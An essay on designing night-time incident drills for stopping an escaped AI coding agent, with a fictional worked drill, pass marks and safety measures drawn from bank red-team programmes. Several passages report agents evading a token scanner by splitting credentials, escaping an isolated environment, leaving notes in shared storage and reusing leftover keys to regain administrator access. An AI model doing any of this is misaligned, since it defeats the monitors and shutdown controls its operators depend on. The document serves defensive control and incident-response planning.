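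We can't tell from these incidents what drills would have changed. If OpenAI had rehearsed its plan, the delays would suggest that the rehearsals were too easy or covered the wrong problems. If it had not, the delays would show only that an unrehearsed plan performed badly, and a rehearsed one might have done no better. No similar company ran drills and then faced the same agents, so we have no comparison case.

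The September delay suggests that experience alone may not be enough to prepare staff for the next emergency. OpenAI had been through a real emergency two months earlier and had a new rule for this kind of alert, yet its staff were not sure whether to stop the run. The people on call may not have worked on the July incident. They also had to decide what to do when an automatic stop failed, a question that does not appear in the July timeline. Organisers could have drilled them on this by disabling the automatic stop on a harmless run, but nobody knows whether the practice would have shortened the delay.

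## A worked drill for a frontier AI developer

No published account describes a developer rehearsing how to stop an escaped agent at night, so the company, times and results in this drill are fictional, though most of the complications come from real incidents. The drill uses the Sunday-night alert about the coding agent that repairs failed software tests.

The organisers begin with a claim that could turn out to be false:

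*At night, the on-call engineer can stop every run of the test-repair agent within 30 minutes of the page, while the manager who usually decides is unreachable.*

The drill can show this claim to be false if the organisers define its terms beforehand, whereas almost any result would be consistent with a vague claim such as "our incident response is effective". "Night" means between midnight and six. The on-call engineer is whoever is on the rota, and the organisers don't swap in a stronger colleague at the last minute. "Every run" includes copies on other clusters and runs that another team started. A run has stopped when it sends no more commands, which the organisers check in the network traffic because a dashboard can be wrong. The clock starts when the page goes out, whether or not the engineer hears it.

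### Where the scenario comes from

This drill draws its complications from past incidents. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders had to interpret an alert from an evaluation in which hacking was normal, so the drill includes a plausible harmless explanation. It also takes away the engineer's AI assistant, because safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigators.

Near misses are more common than incidents and easier to overlook. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several from the internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. In one, the model had trouble with stuck programs and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out, and OpenAI classed the episode as low-severity. An organiser can build a scenario in which the command works and one of the processes it kills is a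 monitoring program.

Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for what could go wrong beyond the incidents and near misses that have already happened. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other dangerous industries, to an AI company whose research agent might smuggle out secret code. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps who or what gives orders to whom. For each order, the analyst asks how harm could result if someone fails to give it, gives it wrongly or at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these failures.

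Mylius's answers for the order to shut down an agent translate easily into drills:

| How the shutdown order can go wrong | What organisers can put in a drill |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it, although data is leaking | A harmless explanation that is false |
| Somebody gives it, although nothing has leaked | A harmless explanation that is true |
| Somebody gives it too late | A manager who does not answer |
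| It stays in force after the problem is solved | A request to restart, with nobody sure who may approve it |

Another hazard on his list is an agent that stores notes in shared files so they survive when its memory is wiped. Eight months after he published the list, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another in a package service. The two cases are not quite the same, and an analysis that lists dozens of hazards will match some later event by luck. But a developer that had followed up this item would have had reason to check what its agents were writing to shared storage.

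The method takes fairly little staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google itself judged, in hindsight, that finding them at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius's analysis is a demonstration based on a published sketch of a company, so a developer would have to repeat it with its own clusters, teams and decision rights.

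### What a replay can test

Organisers can also reuse a recorded incident directly. OpenAI's July 2026 article describes testing new monitors on situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. In one episode, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. Each step looked acceptable on its own, which is why the new monitors examine the whole sequence of actions.

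OpenAI rebuilt a small set of these situations and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity, though it gave no counts. It warned that the model might not repeat the same actions, because its behaviour is partly random and the rebuilt environments were imperfect. Playing a fixed recording to a monitor, as OpenAI did later with the Hugging Face incident, avoids this problem, but the agent in a recording cannot react.

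Neither kind of replay shows whether the monitor is running where the next incident will happen. OpenAI published the article on 20 July, the day its responders linked the company's own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Until then, according to its technical report, OpenAI had used this sort of monitoring mainly on internal coding and much less on research work, such as the evaluations those agents were running in.

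A replay also does not test human decisions. The new monitor could pause a session and ask the user whether to continue, but OpenAI did not report whether users chose well. A developer should therefore run replays often, automatically and during the day, to test its monitors. In the night drill, the recordings supply realistic commands and written reasoning for the engineer to find when she opens the logs.

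### Organising it like a test of a bank

Banks have much more experience with unannounced tests than AI developers do. Since 2014 British financial regulators have run CBEST, a programme in which important firms hire specialists to attack their live systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains the method to participants. TIBER-EU is the European counterpart. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) turns its method into binding rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks.

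Both programmes rely on a small control team. The Bank of England wants a few senior people from the top of the firm's escalation chain, and usually one expert for each system under test. Six people are enough for the night drill. The head of infrastructure leads the team and also plays the unreachable manager. One security engineer builds the simulated activity, and another checks it and watches for real alerts. A researcher pleads for his run, a lawyer intercepts any notice to the authorities, and an outside contractor plays the affected company, because the engineer being tested might recognise a colleague's voice.

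The defenders do not know about the test because, according to the European Commission, staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Under the rules, everyone involved should use a code name where possible. The Bank of England asks the hired testers to report any firm that tries to look better by tipping off its security staff.

The tests take place on live systems. This drill also uses the company's real paging system, job scheduler and stop command, because a practice copy might not have the same faults. The control team can halt a CBEST test at any time if the test might damage a system or interrupt an important service, and the EU rules give the head of the control team a similar power.

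When attackers get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the later stages can still be tested. The drill needs a similar fallback so that one broken alert doesn't use up the whole night. If the monitors have not raised an alert by 02:50, the control team sends the page itself, records that detection failed and continues the drill.

After an EU test, the attackers and defenders write separate reports and then replay the attack together, step by step. They may also try anything the test did not reach. The bank must then write a plan that states each finding's root cause, who is responsible for fixing it, and the risk of leaving it unfixed. An AI developer should copy nearly all of this, but change the order of the reports. In the EU, the defenders receive the attackers' report before they write theirs. After the night drill, the engineer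 should write down what she believed at each stage before she sees the organisers' timeline, because she will find it hard to remember what she was unsure about once she knows what happened.

The bank tests are much larger than this drill, which tests one claim on one night. Attackers in an EU test work for at least 12 weeks and look for any way in. The Bank of England says CBEST is not a pass/fail test, which suits a search for unknown weaknesses. An AI developer making a specific claim about its response needs a pass mark, but a pass mark gives managers more reason to cheat.

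### What the bank tests keep finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. The testers recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and login details that staff kept in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Firms with poorly tuned alerts were less able to notice an attack early, and some monitored their network traffic too loosely to recognise an attacker hiding in it. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

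These problems are not new. The trade publication FIN (2024) reported that the previous year's review had found "continued gaps" in firms' basic defences. Readers cannot tell from these reviews whether the tests work, because the reviews combine results from whichever firms regulators tested in that period. A firm that fixed everything in 2024 may not appear in 2025. Regulators would have to publish results for the same firms over time to show whether the tests help.

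AI developers need to test detection separately, since even closely supervised firms have badly tuned alerts. They also need to retest repairs, as was necessary in Manchester. The Bank of England asks firms to assess whether each fix works.

### The night, minute by minute

The control team prepares 12 simulated runs of the test-repair agent. It puts eleven on the main cluster and the twelfth on a smaller cluster under an older name, because OpenAI was still finding copies of its model several days after it thought it had stopped them all.

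| Time | Inject | Assumption of the plan that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 02:34 | The 12 runs start to probe a decoy network | The monitors notice the probing and page the engineer |
| 02:40 | The page names one run and calls its traffic "unusual" | The engineer can get from one alert to a list of every run |
| 02:44 | A work ticket from Friday mentions a network test this weekend, but for different addresses | Records of permission are clear enough to rule out authorised work |
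| 02:48 | The head of infrastructure and his deputy do not answer | The engineer has the right to order a stop, and knows it |
| 02:51 | The AI assistant that summarises logs refuses to read them | Somebody can read the logs without it |
| 02:54 | An alert reports that someone used one run's credentials to log in to the company's chat system | The responders have another channel with a separate login |
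| 02:58 | A researcher rings to say that one run is six days into a job, and asks her to leave it until morning | Her authority holds when a stop is expensive |
| 03:02 | The company that owns the probed network rings the switchboard | Outside calls reach the responders, and someone is free to answer |
| 03:10 | The 30 minutes end, and nobody mentions it | The responders keep looking for runs they may have missed |
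| 04:10 | The control team ends the drill | |

The control team has to adapt the schedule to what the engineer does. If she calls the head of infrastructure at 02:43, that is when he ignores her call, and if she never opens the AI assistant, its failure doesn't matter.

The ticket is the hardest inject to design. If it is obviously irrelevant, it tests nothing, and if it fully explains the traffic, no reasonable person would stop the runs. Here the addresses in the ticket differ from those in the traffic, so an engineer who compares them can see within a minute or two that the ticket is not the explanation. Someone who reads only the title will probably let the runs continue.

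The chat alert means the agent may be able to read what the responders write. If they keep coordinating the shutdown in the same channel, they could reveal to the agent which copies they have found. A good plan includes a phone bridge or a second messaging service and specifies who decides to switch. The engineer should also check who is calling her. Someone who wanted to delay the stop could pretend to be the researcher or someone from the affected company, much as CBEST's testers fool helpdesks.

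Seven complications in half an hour are a lot, so the company should first drill the stop command during the day, then add complications one or two at a time. Most of the complications might also turn out not to matter. An engineer who knows she is allowed to stop these runs, and has a command that reaches all of them, could finish by 02:50 and hear from the researcher only afterwards. That would be the best possible result, so the organisers should not invent obstacles to keep her busy.

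### Measures and pass marks

The organisers set the pass marks before the drill and give them to someone outside the control team, so that nobody can lower them afterwards. All times run from the page at 02:40. The last column gives an invented result.

| Measure | When the clock stops, or what to count | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise | The engineer declares an incident | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
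| Time to escalate | A second responder starts work | 15 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Time to decide | Someone with the authority orders a stop | 20 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Time to contain | The last simulated run sends no more commands | 30 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Runs missed | Runs of this agent still active after 30 minutes | None | 1 of 12 |
| False stops | Runs of other agents that responders stop | No more than 2 | None |
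| Time to notify | The affected company has an accurate account of what the responders know | 60 minutes, with no false statement | 56 minutes, after a false statement |

In this drill, the responders stopped 11 runs by 03:07, and the dashboard showed every run as ended. An evaluator who relied on the dashboard would have recorded a pass in 27 minutes. At 03:12 the engineer told the affected company that the probing was over. The contractor playing that company called back at 03:25 to say it was still going on, and the responders found a twelfth run at 03:31. They corrected their statement at 03:36. The evaluators recorded the call as help from the control team because a real victim might not have called back.

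The claim fails because of containment and the missed run, and the other measures help explain why. The engineer recognised the incident in good time but took another 14 minutes to give an order, partly because she was still trying to reach the head of infrastructure. Stopping the 11 runs took only four minutes, so a faster stop command would have saved very little time. The company needs to put every run of the agent on one list, whichever cluster it uses, and to tell its engineers plainly that they may stop this agent without asking.

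After those repairs, the company repeats the drill at night with a run on the same small cluster. If the responders pass, the organisers vary later drills by hiding a run somewhere else, choosing another agent, making a different person unavailable or moving the drill to a holiday. They keep the claim and the measures the same so that the company can compare the results.

The right response should also vary between drills. If every drill contains a real escape, an engineer can pass by stopping everything as soon as her phone rings. In perhaps one drill in four, the ticket should cover the right addresses and the activity should be harmless. The engineer then does well if she confirms this and lets the runs continue. If she cannot confirm it within 30 minutes and pauses them, she has followed the rule that OpenAI now uses, so the evaluators should not count the pause as a failure. They should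 record how much work was lost to the pause, because a company that often pauses runs needs better records of permission.

### Keeping the drill safe

The simulated runs are scripts that play back recorded commands. A frontier model would be more realistic, but asking it to imitate an escape could cause a real one. The scripts still have to respond to the company's stop mechanism as a real agent would. If that mechanism works by rejecting the agent's requests for model output, as OpenAI's Control Room does, a script that never makes such requests will keep running. Each script therefore requests output from a small, harmless model through the usual software, discards the output, and halts when the software rejects a request.

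The scripts may contact only the decoy network, which the company owns, and their credentials give access to nothing of value. The second security engineer, who did not build the scripts, verifies this by trying to reach the internet and the company's other systems from where the scripts run. She should test the connections and not just read the configuration, since OpenAI's agents found routes out of an environment that its designers had meant to isolate.

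Responders can do damage as well. The European Commission lists the defenders' own actions among the risks of a bank test, because someone fighting a simulated intruder may shut down a real service. In this drill, a correct stop also ends any real runs of the test-repair agent. The company chooses this agent because its work is easy to repeat, and accepts the loss in advance. The run that the researcher wants to save is one of the scripts. If the engineer orders a pause of all training on the cluster, the control team intercepts the order just before it takes effect. The Bank of England allows a similar compromise, in which testers stop at the point where they could launch a destructive attack.

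Messages to outsiders need the same care. A false report could set off a real response at a government agency or another company. The EU rules require the control team to contain such an escalation. In the drill, the lawyer receives the engineer's report to the regulator, records the time and does not send the report on.

The responders or the control team could mistake a real incident during the drill for part of the exercise. Before the drill starts, the control team lists the ID of every simulated run, and it treats any suspicious activity outside that list as real. The second security engineer watches the live alerts all night, and a rested colleague is ready to take over. If something real happens, the head of infrastructure calls the on-call engineer, gives a phrase reserved for this purpose, and tells her which alerts to ignore. All staff learn the phrase when they join the rota, and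 they treat everything as real until they hear it.

The abort rule has to be short enough for tired staff to apply at three in the morning. Any one member of the control team can end the drill if simulated traffic leaves the decoy network, if a severe real alert arrives, if responders are about to damage a live service and nobody can intercept the order, or if someone becomes seriously distressed.

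After the drill, one person removes any leftover scripts and accounts, and another checks that they are gone. Leftovers like these might help a real agent gain access. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents from a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a storage cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

### Cost, trust and false confidence

This drill might take four people two weeks to prepare and six people one night to run, or about 46 working days in all. The company also loses some of the engineer's work the next day, since she should have it off. Later versions would take less work because the organisers can reuse the scripts and the decoy network. These are guesses, and a large developer may have far more clusters to cover. Companies will object to the time involved, and few AI developers would run a CBEST project every quarter, since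 the average one lasts 9 to 12 months. But much of that time goes on hiring outside specialists, researching likely attackers and spending weeks trying to break in. A developer can limit the work by testing the software often, with little effort each time, and saving the night drills for questions about people.

The harm to trust is harder to estimate. The company wakes an employee, lies to her and measures her mistakes. Neither the European Commission nor the Bank of England says much about how defenders feel afterwards, so a developer can't cite the banks as proof that its staff will accept such a drill. It can ask people for general consent when they join the rota, without giving dates. The injects should never involve a family emergency or an injured colleague. The control team should tell everyone the truth as soon as the drill ends, and the report should identify people by role instead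 of name.

Managers must also keep the results out of performance reviews. An engineer who expects punishment will hide her confusion, which is what the company most needs to know about. The European Commission applies a similar principle to regulators. It strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a bank's test supervise that bank during the test.

Staff may also start to assume that real alerts are drills. Suppose an on-call team receives 20 real severe alerts and four drills a year. One alert in six is then a drill, which gives an engineer who is already tempted to dismiss an alert another excuse. The danger is smaller if she has to respond the same way to both, because she then gains nothing by guessing. The company can check for this effect in its paging system, which records how long engineers take to acknowledge and investigate real alerts. If those times get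 longer in the weeks after a drill, the drills are doing harm, and the company should hold fewer of them.

Teams can learn to pass the drill without getting better at handling incidents. After three drills with a hidden run, engineers will look for one, which is useful, but they may stop looking for anything else. Bank regulators worry about testers who become predictable. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between CBEST assessments, and under DORA a bank that uses its own staff as testers must bring in outsiders for every third test. An AI developer could ask another company's security team to write one scenario a year. It should also hold back a few injects to test later whether people who do well on familiar problems can handle a new one.

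### Incidents too fast for people

A more basic objection is that 30 minutes may be far too long. An agent can copy a password file in seconds, and many agents working together can try more routes than a person can follow. If 30 minutes is too long, the drill measures how quickly people respond after the damage is done.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes circuit breakers from escalating measures. Circuit breakers are set up in advance and act automatically, like a halt in stock trading or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They are also quick to reset. Escalating measures are steps that people authorise one after another, verifying the situation as they go. He recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as agents that interact too fast for anyone to supervise, and escalating measures for an AI system that intentionally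 works against its operators and adapts to what they do.

His framework is about catastrophes, and its most severe measures include shutting down power grids. The distinction is still useful in a much smaller incident, although a developer cannot divide the work exactly as he does. At 02:40 nobody knows whether the coding agent has misread its task or is trying to avoid control. The company needs a circuit breaker that acts before anyone finds out which, and people who can take over if the circuit breaker is not enough.

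For the test-repair agent, the breaker could cut off a run's network access as soon as it contacts an address outside its permitted list. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But if an engineer can restore access in a minute, a false alarm causes little disruption, so the breaker can be much more sensitive than a rule that stops a whole training run. People would still decide whether to pause every run, disconnect the cluster or warn other companies. Those steps are more disruptive, take longer to reverse and depend on facts that can't be assessed with a simple rule.

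The two parts need different tests. Engineers can test the breaker hundreds of times with automated scripts that break the rule in different ways. The night drill should then test how people respond when the breaker fails. In one version, the breaker stops 11 runs and misses the twelfth. In another, it fails completely while the dashboard shows that it worked. The responders then have to notice the problem and stop the runs themselves, as OpenAI's staff had to in September 2026.

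Speed matters less in the decision to restart, and people remain essential to it. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will recreate the conditions in which it arose. He also warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself behind. The drill therefore has a short second part at ten the next morning, with a rested team. The researcher asks for permission to restart his run. The managers on duty must say who can approve it and what evidence they need that the cause is gone. They fail if they approve it because the cluster is clean again, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI on 7 July. They also fail if nobody can approve it, because engineers who have seen one stop drag on for a week will hesitate to order another.

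### What no drill can reproduce

The scripts do not react to the engineer. A capable agent that noticed someone revoking its credentials might create new ones, move to another machine or make its activity look like ordinary work. A person could steer the scripts during the drill, as attackers do in the bank tests, but would probably be slower than a real agent and think of different tricks. The company could make the drill more realistic by using a real model with permission to resist, but it would then have to contain a model that was trying to escape.

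The drill cannot impose the real stakes either. The engineer feels useful pressure while she believes the incident is real. But the organisers have made sure that no hospital loses its records and no six-day job is lost. Once she knows they do this, she may be bolder in the next drill than she would be in a real incident. Her managers feel even less pressure, because several of them know from the start that it is a drill.

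A one-night drill also cannot reproduce an incident that lasts for weeks, as OpenAI's did. Over that time, people get tired, go on holiday and disagree about what they have already checked. A company could extend the drill to two or three days, but this would keep its security staff from real work for longer, and the control team would find it increasingly hard to keep the secret.
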